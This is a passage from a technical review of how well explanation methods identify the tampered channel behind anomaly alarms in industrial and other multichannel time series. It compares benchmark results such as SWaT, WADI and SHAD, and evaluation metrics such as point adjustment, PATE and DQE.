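With the correlation of 0.8 that Blum and colleagues used, the healthy sensor gets 32% of the total. Its value grows with the square of the attack's size, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold, and their test would flag the healthy sensor as faulty. But the attacked sensor always has the higher value in this calculation, so a ranking would still put it first. An operator who reads a conditional explanation as a ranked list is therefore less likely to blame the healthy sensor than one who treats every channel above a cutoff as faulty.

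Takeishi and Kawahara considered it "not realistic" to estimate a conditional distribution when an anomaly is present, because anomalous readings are usually unlike anything in the training data. Searching for similar windows avoids this estimate, since every replacement comes from a real recording. But the search returns the three closest windows even if none is close, so the software should report their distances with the attributions.

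Mishra and colleagues say their search matches the "non-anomalous sensors" in the current window, but the operator doesn't yet know which sensors those are when an alarm sounds. Matching on readings from before the onset would keep the false values out of the search, but it requires knowing when the anomaly began, and it would choose the wrong operating mode if the plant had legitimately changed modes since then.

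## Controlled tests: does the explanation name the channel that was tampered with?

The two-channel examples show how an explanation can attribute an alarm to a healthy channel. To find out how often this happens on realistic data, researchers tamper with a channel, wait for the detector to raise an alarm, and check how high the explanation ranks that channel.

### Early tests

Garg and colleagues tested channel rankings on four datasets in 2021. They supplied the start and end of every event, so each method only had to rank the channels by their anomaly scores over that period. A ranking counted as correct if its top three included at least one affected channel. This criterion is more lenient than top-3 recall when an event affects several channels.

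| Dataset | Channels | Correct, one autoencoder per channel | Correct, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMDS (sugar factory) | 32 | 96% | 71% |
| SMD (computer servers) | 38 | 95% | 96% |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 51 | 63% | 31% |
| WADI (water distribution) | 123 | 54% | 50% |

Small autoencoders that each handle a single channel gave the best results overall. The last column shows a baseline that scores the readings directly, without a model. None of the models beat this baseline on SMD, so a 95% success rate there is little evidence of how well a detector explains its alarms. On SWaT, the autoencoders doubled the baseline's success rate but still missed more than a third of the events, even with the event times supplied.

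Other early results on SWaT looked better. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that ranking channels by raw error located eight of ten attacks within the top one to four channels, depending on the attack. Fung and colleagues point out that Kravchik and Shabtai did not report results for the other attacks in the dataset. Even if the ten attacks were a random sample, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

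### Raw-error ranking at the first alarm

Fung and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 156 manipulations of single channels. The attacks on SWaT supplied 43 of them, and attacks on WADI, another testbed in Singapore, supplied 24. An attack on two channels counts as two manipulations. The other 89 come from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that engineers often use to test control systems. For each simulated manipulation, they ran the plant for 40 hours and replaced one channel's values with a value two, three or five standard deviations from its average. The simulator computed how the rest of the plant reacted. They planned 100 runs, but 11 triggered an emergency shutdown and yielded no data.

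The tests used five detectors. Three are neural networks that forecast all the channels from the last 50 readings. One is a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns in time, and the others are recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), which process the readings in order and retain information from earlier ones. The remaining two detectors treat each channel separately. The autoregressive model predicts a channel from its own last ten readings with a linear formula, and PASAD measures how far a channel's recent signal has departed from its usual shape.

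To compare plants of different sizes, Fung and colleagues introduced a measure called AvgRank. If the explanation of manipulation $i$ puts the manipulated channel in position $r_i$ out of $d_i$ channels, then over $N$ manipulations

$$\text{AvgRank}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{d_i}.$$

Lower is better, and a random ranking gets about 0.5. These are the results for raw-error ranking at the first alarm:

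| Detector | Manipulations detected | Correct channel ranked first | In top 5 | In top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Autoregressive | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

Even the CNN ranked the wrong channel first for 61% of the detected manipulations. Its 39% success rate isn't directly comparable with the 80% from the earlier test, because Kravchik and Shabtai looked at up to four channels. The top-5 column is a fairer comparison. The neural networks reached 55% to 63% there, still well below 80%, although ten attacks are too few to make the earlier figure reliable.

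The CNN's AvgRank of 0.187 corresponds to about tenth place among 51 channels. But the top channel was wrong in 61% of cases, and if every plant had 51 channels, the tampered channel would average about 15th place in those cases. So the ranking tends to be either exactly right or of little use, and the operator can't tell which from the ranking alone.

Each detector's percentages cover only the manipulations it caught, so the rows describe different sets of events. The CNN raised an alarm and ranked the right channel first in 26% of all 156 manipulations.

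Fung and colleagues think the autoregressive model and PASAD did worst because they treat each channel separately. When a pump responds to a false tank level, these detectors can flag the pump's behaviour as unusual but can't detect that it fits the reading the pump received. This can't be the whole explanation, because the autoencoders that did best in Garg and colleagues' tests also treat each channel separately. The thresholds may have contributed. For the autoregressive model and PASAD, Fung and colleagues used the 99.5th percentile of normal scores, which one normal reading in 200 exceeds. SWaT attacks last from about two minutes to nearly half an hour, so a score could easily cross that threshold by chance during an attack. Some of the "detected" manipulations may therefore be false alarms, and an explanation of a false alarm couldn't be expected to identify the manipulated channel.

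### Attribution methods in a clean test

Fung and colleagues compared raw-error ranking with eight attribution methods: saliency maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, expected gradients (which average over many normal reference windows), LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and a simple replacement test. They began with an artificial test that removes all other sources of error:

1. Take a window of normal data and record the detector's prediction.
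2. Treat that prediction as the true next reading, so that the error is exactly zero.
3. Shift one channel in the window by two standard deviations and run the detector again.
4. Compare the new prediction with the recorded one, and check whether the explanation ranks the shifted channel first.

Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best. For the CNN on SWaT, raw-error ranking had an AvgRank more than six times that of saliency maps or SHAP, and over four times that of LEMNA. But the test puts raw errors at a disadvantage because only the input window contains the false values. The "true" next reading stays normal, so the largest error may fall on another channel, as it did in the two-channel example, where B had the largest error at step 6.

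Integrated gradients did worse than plain saliency maps, even though Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to fix a weakness of those maps. Fung and colleagues suggest that no single reference window or sample of windows represents an industrial plant's normal behaviour well. The two-mode example in the previous section shows how an average reference can hide a fault.

On the real and simulated attacks, the advantage over raw errors disappeared at the first alarm, and it returned only when the window began when the attack did.

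### Large and small manipulations, sensors and actuators

To see which attacks are hardest to explain, Fung and colleagues used windows that begin when the attack does. They took the start times from labels that an operator would not have, so these results are more favourable than those at a real alarm.

The size of a manipulation is the distance between the largest false value and the channel's normal average, in standard deviations. The SWaT manipulations range from 0.06 to 36. Larger manipulations got better ranks with every method. The correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the size was between −0.34 and −0.45 for the neural networks' raw errors and between −0.43 and −0.61 for saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA. Explanations therefore work best on the large deviations that an operator is most likely to notice without help.

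The type of channel also mattered. The figures below are AvgRanks for the CNN:

| Method | Sensors | Actuators with a continuous setting | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-error ranking | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

Raw errors worked about twice as well for sensors as for actuators. The attribution methods worked best for continuous actuators, such as a valve that can be 40% open, possibly because they can connect an actuator with the sensors it influences. All four methods did poorly for on/off devices. Fung and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods fail there because they treat the two states as points on a continuous scale, so they may evaluate the detector for a pump that is half on.

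The effects of size and type probably overlap. A valve that is normally open half the time has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so forcing it open is a manipulation of size 1, compared with an average of 3.25 in the real attacks. An on/off device can't take an extreme value, so its state is wrong only if it occurs at the wrong time. Attackers can also choose manipulations that are harder to attribute.

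### Combining the methods

Because raw errors and attribution methods fail on different attacks, Fung and colleagues combined them. Their ensemble rescales three sets of attributions to a common range and adds them up, with extra weight on the attribution methods for actuators:

$$\phi_j=\begin{cases}\phi_j^{\text{error}}+\phi_j^{\text{saliency}}+\phi_j^{\text{LEMNA}} & \text{if } j \text{ is a sensor}\\[2pt] \phi_j^{\text{error}}+\beta\,\phi_j^{\text{saliency}}+\beta\,\phi_j^{\text{LEMNA}} & \text{if } j \text{ is an actuator.}\end{cases}$$

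The best values of $\beta$ were between 1.5 and 3.25, and Fung and colleagues recommend 2.5. For the LSTM on SWaT, ranking channels by raw error at the first alarm left the manipulated channel out of the top five in roughly 50% of cases and out of the top ten in roughly 40%. The best ensemble reduced these figures to about 30% and 20%.

Some of this gain may not carry over to a new plant. Fung and colleagues chose $\beta$ using the same attacks they report results on, and the best ensemble used windows from 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, while the raw errors came from the alarm itself. The ensemble is also better only on average. In a sample run that accompanies their code, the channel manipulated in SWaT attack 1 had an average position of 1.3 in the saliency map's ranking over the 150 seconds from the first alarm, compared with 2.8 for the ensemble and 14.0 for raw errors. Since an operator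 can't know in advance which method will suit an attack, the ensemble is still the safer choice.

### Storage clusters and the problem of labels

Results are less encouraging on SHAD, a benchmark that Stanzione and colleagues built from data-storage clusters. Each of its 215 recordings covers 18 hours of a cluster with three storage servers, with one reading a minute. In 83 recordings, nothing goes wrong. In the others, the team disconnected disks, cut off or slowed down a server's network connection, or killed some of the storage programs running on a server. They logged what they did and when, so the labels don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the data.

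The near-random rankings mentioned earlier came from each detector's own channel-by-channel scores. The detectors were a CNN that forecasts the next reading, OmniAnomaly, and KMeansAD, which measures the distance from a stretch of data to the nearest cluster of similar stretches. The measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for affected channels near the top:

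| Fault | Channels labelled as affected (average) | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| One server cut off | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Server slowed down | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Storage programs on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
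| Storage programs on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The benchmark has nine types of fault, which gives 27 comparisons between a detector and the random ranking. The detector did better in seven, by at most 0.03, and worse in 18.

The scores were lowest for disk faults, which affect few channels. A random ranking is also less likely to put an affected channel near the top when fewer channels are affected, so the low scores alone don't show that disk faults are harder to explain. Four channels are 2% of the 171 in each recording and 47 are 27%, close to the random scores of 0.02 and 0.26. The scores should therefore be judged by their difference from the random score, which was small or negative for every type of fault.

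As with SWaT, the labels mark only what the team targeted, so the test may be too strict. When a server drops off the network, about a third of client requests fail, and throughput falls across the whole cluster. A ranking that puts the cluster's total throughput first would get no credit, even though that channel did behave abnormally.

In another respect, the labels are too broad. Exactly 47 channels describe each server and its disks, so the labels apparently mark all 47 whenever a fault hits that server. Killing one of a server's six storage programs may leave many of those channels looking normal, but a ranking still gets credit for naming them.

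Whether the labels are fair depends on what the operator wants to know. An operator who has to replace a failed disk needs the name of that disk, so a list of its side effects is a wrong answer. But if the operator wants to know which channels behaved abnormally, the labels leave out correct answers.

All three detectors may have scored 0.00 on single disks because the labels are too strict, counting only the missing disk's four channels as correct. The system starts rebuilding the lost data on other disks, and this extra activity may stand out more than those four channels. Scoring the same rankings against a list of every channel that measurably changed would show how much of the failure is due to the labels. Stanzione and colleagues tested only the detectors' own scores, so their result is evidence against using raw scores as explanations but doesn't show how SHAP or integrated gradients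 would do on the same data.

### What the benchmark anomalies look like

The kind of anomaly in the data affects what any of these tests can show. Garg and colleagues judged from descriptions and plots that most benchmark anomalies are departures of a channel from its own history, not broken relations between channels. In *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) measured this on eight benchmarks, including SWaT, WADI and SMD.

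They compared each labelled anomaly $\mathcal{A}$ with the 300 normal time steps before it. With $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ for the average and standard deviation of channel $c$ over those steps, they computed

$$z_c=\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{|x_{t,c}-\mu_c|}{\sigma_c}$$

and counted the anomaly as visible in a single channel if any $z_c$ was above 3. For anomalies of at least ten time steps, they also checked whether the correlation between any two channels had changed by more than 0.1. Of the 373 anomalies that were long enough, none showed a change in correlation without a deviation in a single channel. Two appeared when they raised the limit on $z_c$ to 4. Even with the least favourable settings they tried, the number was 34, or about 9%.

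However, the limit of 3 is easy to exceed by chance. Pinet and colleagues used 31 channels of SWaT, so a five-minute anomaly contains 9,300 readings. If these were independent and normally distributed, about 25 of them would be more than three standard deviations from the average with nothing wrong. The duration of the deviations is stronger evidence, because chance can't explain it. In the median anomaly, some channel was more than ten standard deviations from its recent average for 87% of the time on SWaT and 95% on WADI.

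The exceptions include 1,056 very short anomalies in SWAN-SF, a solar weather dataset. They showed no deviation in any channel and were too short for the correlation test. In two spacecraft datasets, nearly all the channels are binary, so Pinet and colleagues searched for unusual shapes instead. This method missed ten of 74 anomalies. Those ten also looked normal to the eye, so their labels may be wrong.

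Pinet and colleagues also checked that their method would recognise broken relations between channels if the benchmarks contained any. They generated nine related wave-shaped channels and disturbed the relations between them without changing the range of values in any channel. The method classified 99.2% of these cases correctly. A simple linear autoencoder given all nine channels together detected one type of disturbance almost perfectly, while the same autoencoder applied to each channel separately did little better than chance. However, changing a recent detector called CrossAD so that it could combine channels did not improve its results on any of seven real benchmarks.

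Good results on these benchmarks therefore do not show that a detector can use relations between channels. The same limit applies to explanations. For example, Mishra and colleagues' conditional method has good recall on SWaT, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a running pump with zero flow.

These anomalies are easy to see but hard to attribute, because the channel with a large $z_c$ need not be the one the attacker manipulated. The smallest manipulation in SWaT moved a channel by only 0.06 standard deviations, and a valve forced open has an ordinary reading. The large deviation may instead be in a tank that fills up as a result. A ranking that puts the tank first has found the most abnormal channel but still fails the test. Pinet and colleagues ask dataset providers to label which channels carry the anomaly at each time step, which would help distinguish the deviating channels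 from the manipulated ones.

### When nobody knows the true channel

Most real alarms come without a record of the responsible channel, so researchers also use tests that don't need one. *Explainable Anomaly Detection on High-Dimensional Time Series Data* (Rad, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes and uses an early example, the Exathlon benchmark. It contains 93 recordings of programs running on Spark, a system that spreads data processing over many computers, and each recording has 2,283 channels. The 97 labelled anomalies are of six kinds, such as a burst of input or a competing program that takes up the processor. The labels give separate time spans for the original disturbance and its later effects, but they don't list the affected channels.

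Exathlon instead scores an explanation on its length and its stability. To measure stability, Rad and colleagues repeat the explanation several times, each time on a random 80% of the anomalous data, and pool the channels that it names. If $p_j$ is the share of the pooled list that channel $j$ takes up, and $m$ is the average number of channels per explanation, the score is

$$\frac{2^{H}}{m},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j .$$

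The best score is 1, which means that five explanations all name the same single channel. If each names a different one, the score is 5. Stability matters because an operator can't act on a list that changes with every run, but a method that always named the same irrelevant channel would also score 1.

Rad and colleagues found that three existing methods, including LIME, could not produce good explanations with so many channels. Results improved greatly after they grouped correlated channels and kept only the most informative ones. They also describe an earlier case in which an anomaly detection model gave weight to 30 of 345 inputs. The expert who studied the anomaly used two of those inputs to explain it, which the model had ranked 23rd and 24th.

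Deletion tests examine the detector more directly. They replace the part of the input that an explanation highlights and check whether the anomaly score falls, much as the cumulative prediction difference does for time steps. The difficulty is to find a replacement that looks normal. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, use the detector's own reconstruction. They worked with ten-second sound recordings of an industrial wood planer, which jams or receives uneven boards. A recording becomes a table of loudness in 80 frequency bands over time, and an autoencoder rebuilds the table. If $e(x)$ is the reconstruction error of the original recording and $e(x')$ is the error after the replacement, the faithfulness score is

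$$F=\max\left(1-\frac{e(x')}{e(x)},\,0\right).$$

A score of 0.8 means that replacing the highlighted part removed 80% of the error, while a score near 0 means that replacing it made little difference.

A high $F$ shows that the detector's result depended on the highlighted part, but that part may still be a healthy channel, as with the replacements that Srinivasan and colleagues searched for. At step 6 of the two-channel example, an explanation that highlights the healthy channel B would send a technician to the wrong instrument, yet it gets a perfect $F$ of 1 because setting B to its predicted value removes the whole error. An explanation that highlights the false reading A(5) gets 0.75, because A(6) is still false and the anomaly score falls only from 16 to 4.

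This preference is partly built into the method, because a raw-error map highlights the places where the input and the reconstruction differ most, and the test replaces exactly those places with the reconstruction. Even a correct explanation can fail the test if the autoencoder reconstructs an abnormal sound so well that the replacement is abnormal too.

To check correctness separately, Elrashid and colleagues had experts mark the abnormal intervals in 46 recordings. They compared the explanations with these marks using an F-score, which combines the share of highlighted moments that were correct with the share of marked intervals that the explanation found. Saliency maps on an autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of its input scored highest, at 0.63 out of 1. For the same autoencoder, raw-error maps scored as the most faithful. One version of the deletion test replaced only seconds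 that the experts had also marked, so its scores reflect the experts' judgement as well as the detector's behaviour.

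## Timing experiments: early and late alarms and the explanations they yield

An attribution over the detector's window can only point to readings that are in the window when the alarm sounds. The neural networks that Fung and colleagues tested predict each reading from the previous 50. If an attack begins at step 0, an alarm at step $t$ comes from a window that runs from step $t-50$ to step $t-1$:

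| Alarm at step | Steps in the window | Steps before the onset | Steps since the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −45 to 4 | 45 | 5 |
| 25 | −25 to 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 0 to 49 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 100 to 149 | 0 | 50 |

An alarm at step 5 is hard to attribute because the window holds only a few false readings among 45 normal ones. An alarm at step 0 is even harder, because the false reading is the newest one and the window holds only normal data.

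By step 150 the whole window is abnormal, but its oldest reading comes from 100 steps after the onset, so no attribution over that window can mark the onset. At one reading per second, the rest of the plant has also had two and a half minutes to react, so a pump controlled by a false tank level has been running for a while. Explaining the change in the score between two neighbouring windows doesn't help, since both lie after the onset. A longer window would reach further back, but the explanation would have to divide the score among more readings, which number 10,200 for a 200-step window on SWaT.

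### Early and late alarms compared

Few alarms come at a convenient moment. Of the CNN's 103 detections, 52 came in steps 0 to 49, 10 in steps 50 to 99 and 41 later. The other two networks show the same gap in the middle, with 12 of 86 detections for the GRU and 9 of 113 for the LSTM. The CNN's AvgRanks at the first alarm (the tampered channel's average position as a fraction of all channels, so lower is better) were:

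| Method | Alarm in steps 0–49 | Alarm in steps 50–99 | Alarm at step 100 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-error ranking | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.095 |
| Saliency map | 0.304 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.279 | 0.113 | 0.182 |
| LEMNA | 0.388 | 0.122 | 0.096 |

Fung and colleagues conclude that explanations are usually worst for alarms in the first 50 steps and best for alarms in the next 50. The first claim is well supported, since early alarms had the worst AvgRank in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and method. Support for the second is weaker because, although the middle group was best in 8 of the 12 combinations, it contains only 9 to 12 manipulations per network.

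Raw errors don't fit the pattern. On the CNN's latest alarms they had an AvgRank of 0.095, better than any method achieved in the middle group, and the GRU's raw errors were also at their best on the latest alarms. This would be surprising if the spreading disturbance hides the tampered channel.

This is probably because each column of the table contains different attacks. Fung and colleagues also followed the CNN's explanations over the 150 steps after the attacks began. Raw errors started out accurate and got worse, while saliency maps and LEMNA started out poor and improved. So raw errors do seem to deteriorate as an attack goes on, and the attacks that took longest to detect may be ones that raw errors explain well. Many of them could be attacks on sensors, for example, which raw errors rank about twice as well as attacks on actuators. The three groups aren't enough to confirm this, because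 a difference between columns could come from the delay or from the attacks.

### Two windows on the same attack

A better comparison keeps the attack fixed and changes only the window. For every detected manipulation, Fung and colleagues computed one explanation from the window at the first alarm and another from the window that starts exactly at the onset:

| Method | CNN, at alarm | CNN, from onset | GRU, at alarm | GRU, from onset | LSTM, at alarm | LSTM, from onset |
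|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-error ranking | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.248 | 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.139 | 0.214 | 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.242 | 0.083 | 0.236 | 0.107 |

Every attribution method improved on every network, and raw errors hardly changed. LEMNA improved the most. On a plant with 51 channels, its improvement for the CNN would move the tampered channel from about 13th to about 6th in the ranking.

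Most of LEMNA's gain must come from early alarms. For the CNN's alarms at step 50 or later, LEMNA already had an AvgRank of 0.101 with the window at the alarm. Even if the better window had ranked the tampered channel first in all of those cases, that would account for less than two-fifths of the total improvement. For an early alarm, the window that starts at the onset ends after the alarm, so improving the explanation means waiting until the window has filled with abnormal readings.

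The same window also works for attacks that set off no alarm. The CNN missed 53 manipulations, and LEMNA's AvgRank for them was 0.106, about the same as for the ones it detected. Ranking by raw error did much worse on missed attacks than on detected ones (0.334 against 0.164), which makes sense because an error too small to raise the alarm is often too small to rank first. LEMNA instead explains the prediction for the worst-predicted channel, however small the total error is. Its AvgRank worsened more on the GRU, from 0.083 for detected attacks to 0.136 for missed ones.

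Attackers can also cause the delay deliberately. In the chemical-plant simulator, Fung and colleagues moved sensors by two standard deviations in three ways: by replacing the reading with a constant, by adding a constant to the real reading so that its natural noise remained, or by raising it gradually in a straight line. They compared the five cases in which all three networks detected every version. These are the CNN's results:

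| Manipulation | Average delay | Raw-error AvgRank | Saliency map AvgRank | SHAP AvgRank | LEMNA AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 200 s | 0.075 | 0.287 | 0.223 | 0.117 |
| Added constant | 694 s | 0.140 | 0.536 | 0.415 | 0.423 |
| Gradual rise | 1,232 s | 0.147 | 0.619 | 0.362 | 0.551 |

LEMNA's ranking went from good to slightly worse than random, while the ranking by raw errors worsened much less. There were only five cases, and a gradual rise looks different from a sudden jump whenever the alarm comes, so the delay itself may not be the cause. Still, an operator who gets a late alarm has some reason to look at the raw errors as well as the attribution.

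### Choosing a window without knowing the onset

All these experiments use the start time from the attack log to choose the better window, but nobody in a working plant has that log. The operator knows when the alarm sounded but not whether the trouble began five seconds or twenty minutes earlier, and so can't tell which way or how far to move the window. The useful window is slightly after an early alarm, or before a late one, possibly by many window lengths.

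Fung and colleagues call their onset window a "best guess" and don't recommend any fixed timing. They advise using attributions after the event as well as in real time, with a data historian, the software that archives a plant's readings. An engineer can then move the window back and forth, recompute the explanation and use knowledge of the process to judge where the trouble began. Fung and colleagues suggest that the best input comes shortly after the anomaly starts, for example about 25 seconds later, so that it includes some of the plant's response but isn't dominated by side effects.

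This is sensible, but they didn't test whether engineers can find the right window that way. The search also risks being circular, since an engineer who already suspects a certain valve may stop at the window that ranks it first. For attacks that the detector missed, the engineer would first need some other sign of trouble, such as an overflowing tank or a suspicious login.

For an operator who can't wait for such an analysis, their ensemble of methods works best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Waiting that long helps if the alarm was early, but if it was late, the wait moves the window even further from the onset.

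### What counts as an early alarm

An alarm that sounds before the labelled onset could be a response to a real precursor, such as a bearing that warms up before it fails. It could also be a false alarm that happens to precede a fault, or a correct alarm for a fault that was labelled too late. The three cases look the same in the anomaly score, but the explanation relates to the fault only in the first and third.

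Labels are often imprecise enough for the third possibility to matter. Yang, Liu and colleagues point out in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) that the boundaries of an anomaly can be ambiguous and that annotators disagree about them. SWaT's labels are unusually precise because its team logged when it launched each attack. But a small or gradual manipulation may not make the data look abnormal until after the logged start.

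Labelling start times accurately in spacecraft data takes a lot of work. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, in *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft*, labelled years of telemetry from three missions. The engineers' anomaly reports gave only approximate times and a small fraction of the affected channels, so the team went through the whole signal again, took special care over the start time in each channel, and used detection algorithms to find events that people had overlooked. Even so, they describe one 11-day event whose start is hard to place because the signals change so slowly. Using algorithms to refine the labels may also slightly raise the scores of similar algorithms in later tests.

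Late alarms can be just as ambiguous. In one of the missions, an anomaly comes directly before a rare but harmless event that the operators commanded. A slightly late alarm for the anomaly would look like a false alarm triggered by the command, and its explanation might describe the command's effects.

An alarm just after the onset may be luck. About one normal reading in 2,000 exceeds the CNN's threshold. If such readings were scattered independently, chance alone would put an alarm in the first 50 steps of about 4 of the 156 manipulations, compared with the 52 early detections observed. However, the attacks on SWaT and WADI came one after another, and a plant still settling from the previous attack could produce high scores much more often. An explanation of a lucky alarm would point to whatever was fluctuating at the time, so lucky alarms may be one reason early explanations ranked the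 tampered channel so badly.

### How point adjustment hides delay

The most common way of scoring detectors, point adjustment, ignores delay. A single alarm anywhere inside a labelled anomaly counts as if the detector had flagged every step of it. Yang and colleagues give a practical reason for this, that one alert is often enough to start an investigation. But if a detector raises its only alarm in the last second of a ten-minute attack, it gets credit for all 600 seconds.

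Suppose a detector ignores the data and raises an alarm at random in 1% of seconds, and 12% of the recording is anomalous, about the share in SWaT, in stretches of ten minutes each. Then 99.8% of the stretches contain at least one alarm, and the first comes about 100 seconds after the onset on average. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of flagged steps that are anomalous with the share of anomalous steps that are flagged. This detector's F1 is 0.96 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it.

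Ghorbani, Reinders and Tax (2024), in *PATE*, report almost the same pair of scores for two recent detectors on SWaT. In their results, AUC-ROC measures how well the anomaly scores separate anomalous steps from normal ones, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. PATE is their own measure, with a best value of 1:

| Detector | Point-adjusted F1 | Standard F1 | AUC-ROC | PATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
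| DCdetector | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| AnomalyTrans | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| USAD | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The two detectors with near-chance AUC-ROC rank first by point-adjusted F1. Researchers who choose a detector by this score and then explain its alarms may therefore be explaining noise, because no attribution method can recover the tampered channel from an alarm unrelated to the tampering.

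One variant gives credit only if an alarm comes within the first $k$ steps of the anomaly, and otherwise counts the whole event as missed. With $k=50$, the random detector would catch only 39% of the ten-minute anomalies. But Yang and colleagues note that the choice of $k$ is subjective. A plant that can overflow in a minute needs a different limit from a satellite with a slow thermal drift.

### Scores that count timing

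Kotowski and colleagues asked spacecraft engineers what they need from a detector and ranked the answers. Avoiding false alarms and finding the anomalies came first, followed by naming the affected subsystems and channels. Timing and avoiding repeated alarms ranked lower. The researchers write that an algorithm that doesn't list the affected channels has little practical use and may reduce operators' trust.

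Their timing score comes from a survey of engineers on several missions. Let $x$ be the time from the labelled onset to the start of the detection, negative if the detection is early. Let $\beta$ be the length of the anomaly, and let $\alpha$ be the same length or the time since the previous anomaly began, whichever is shorter. With $e\approx2.718$, the score is

$$q(x)=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{x+\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{e} & -\alpha<x\le 0\\[8pt] \dfrac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{x}{\beta-x}\right)^{e}} & 0<x<\beta\\[8pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

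For a ten-minute anomaly with no other anomaly nearby, this gives:

| Distance from the onset | Score if early | Score if late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 minutes | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 5 minutes | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Early detections lose more because an operator who can't yet see anything wrong will assume the alarm is false. For attribution, the curve's penalty for delay is very light. An alarm one minute late loses almost nothing, but at one reading per second, a 50-step window ending at that alarm no longer contains the onset.

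The benchmark scores channels separately. For each event, it compares the channels that the detector flagged with the channels that the labels mark as affected, and combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

The formula favours precision. If an anomaly affects six channels, a list of only three of them scores 0.83, while a list of all six plus six healthy ones scores 0.56. Spacecraft engineers would rather miss some channels than search through many irrelevant ones.

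The timing score doesn't depend on which channel the detector flagged, and the channel score doesn't depend on when during the event the detector flagged it. A detector could therefore get full marks on both by flagging a side effect immediately and the channel where the trouble began hours later. Combining the two scores would require comparing each channel's detection time with the time the anomaly started in that channel. Kotowski and colleagues considered a timing score of this kind but decided that the first detection matters most, because it already prompts the operator to act.

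Pruning a detector's alarms to reduce false ones can make the remaining alarms more believable but less useful for identifying in which channels and when an anomaly began. On a small set of channels from the first mission, pruning raised the precision of the forecasting detector Telemanom from 0.148 to 0.999 but cut its recall from 0.894 to 0.424. Across the benchmark, pruning also significantly lowered the channel and timing scores.

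PATE puts buffer zones before and after each anomaly and gives partial credit for alarms inside them. For an anomaly from step $i$ to step $n$ with an early buffer of $b$ steps, an alarm at step $t$ in that buffer gets the weight

$$w(t)=1-\frac{\sum_{y=i}^{n}|y-t|}{\sum_{y=i}^{n}|y-(i-b)|}.$$

With a 50-step buffer, PATE gives an alarm 25 steps before a 10-step anomaly a weight of 0.46, and the same alarm before a 100-step anomaly a weight of 0.25. It applies these weights only if the detector also flags part of the anomaly, and otherwise counts the early alarm as false. In one of Ghorbani and colleagues' synthetic examples, an early alarm that stopped before the onset scored 0.03, while one that continued into the anomaly scored 0.76.

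This rule is a reasonable guard against early alarms that are right only by chance, but it can only be applied afterwards, because an operator who receives an early alarm can't know whether the detector will later flag the anomaly. The rule also doesn't check the explanation, since the early alarm and the later detection could point to unrelated channels.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *DQE*, divide the time around each anomaly into the anomaly itself, a near-miss zone on either side and everything further away. Any alarm inside the anomaly earns the full capture score, whether it comes in the first second or the last, so the measure doesn't penalise delay within the event. In the near-miss zone, the score is

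$$\left(1-\frac{\eta}{L}\right)\left(1-\frac{\xi}{L}\right)\left(1-\frac{\zeta}{L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the length of the zone on one side, $\eta$ is the gap between the anomaly and the nearest alarm, $\xi$ is the alarms' average distance from the anomaly and $\zeta$ is their total duration. With $L=50$, a two-second alarm that ends 10 seconds before the onset gets 0.60. An identical alarm that begins 10 seconds after the anomaly has ended also gets 0.60, although only the first could have served as a warning.

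Li and colleagues designed DQE mainly to reward detectors that find every event, and it does this well. In one of their examples, a detector that flagged a small part of every anomaly scored 1.00 on DQE, while one that fully covered one anomaly and missed the rest scored 0.20. The second detector scored higher on PATE, 0.64 to 0.56. A high DQE score is therefore good evidence that a detector detects events, but it doesn't show that the alarms come soon enough for a useful explanation.

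### Timing the explanation itself

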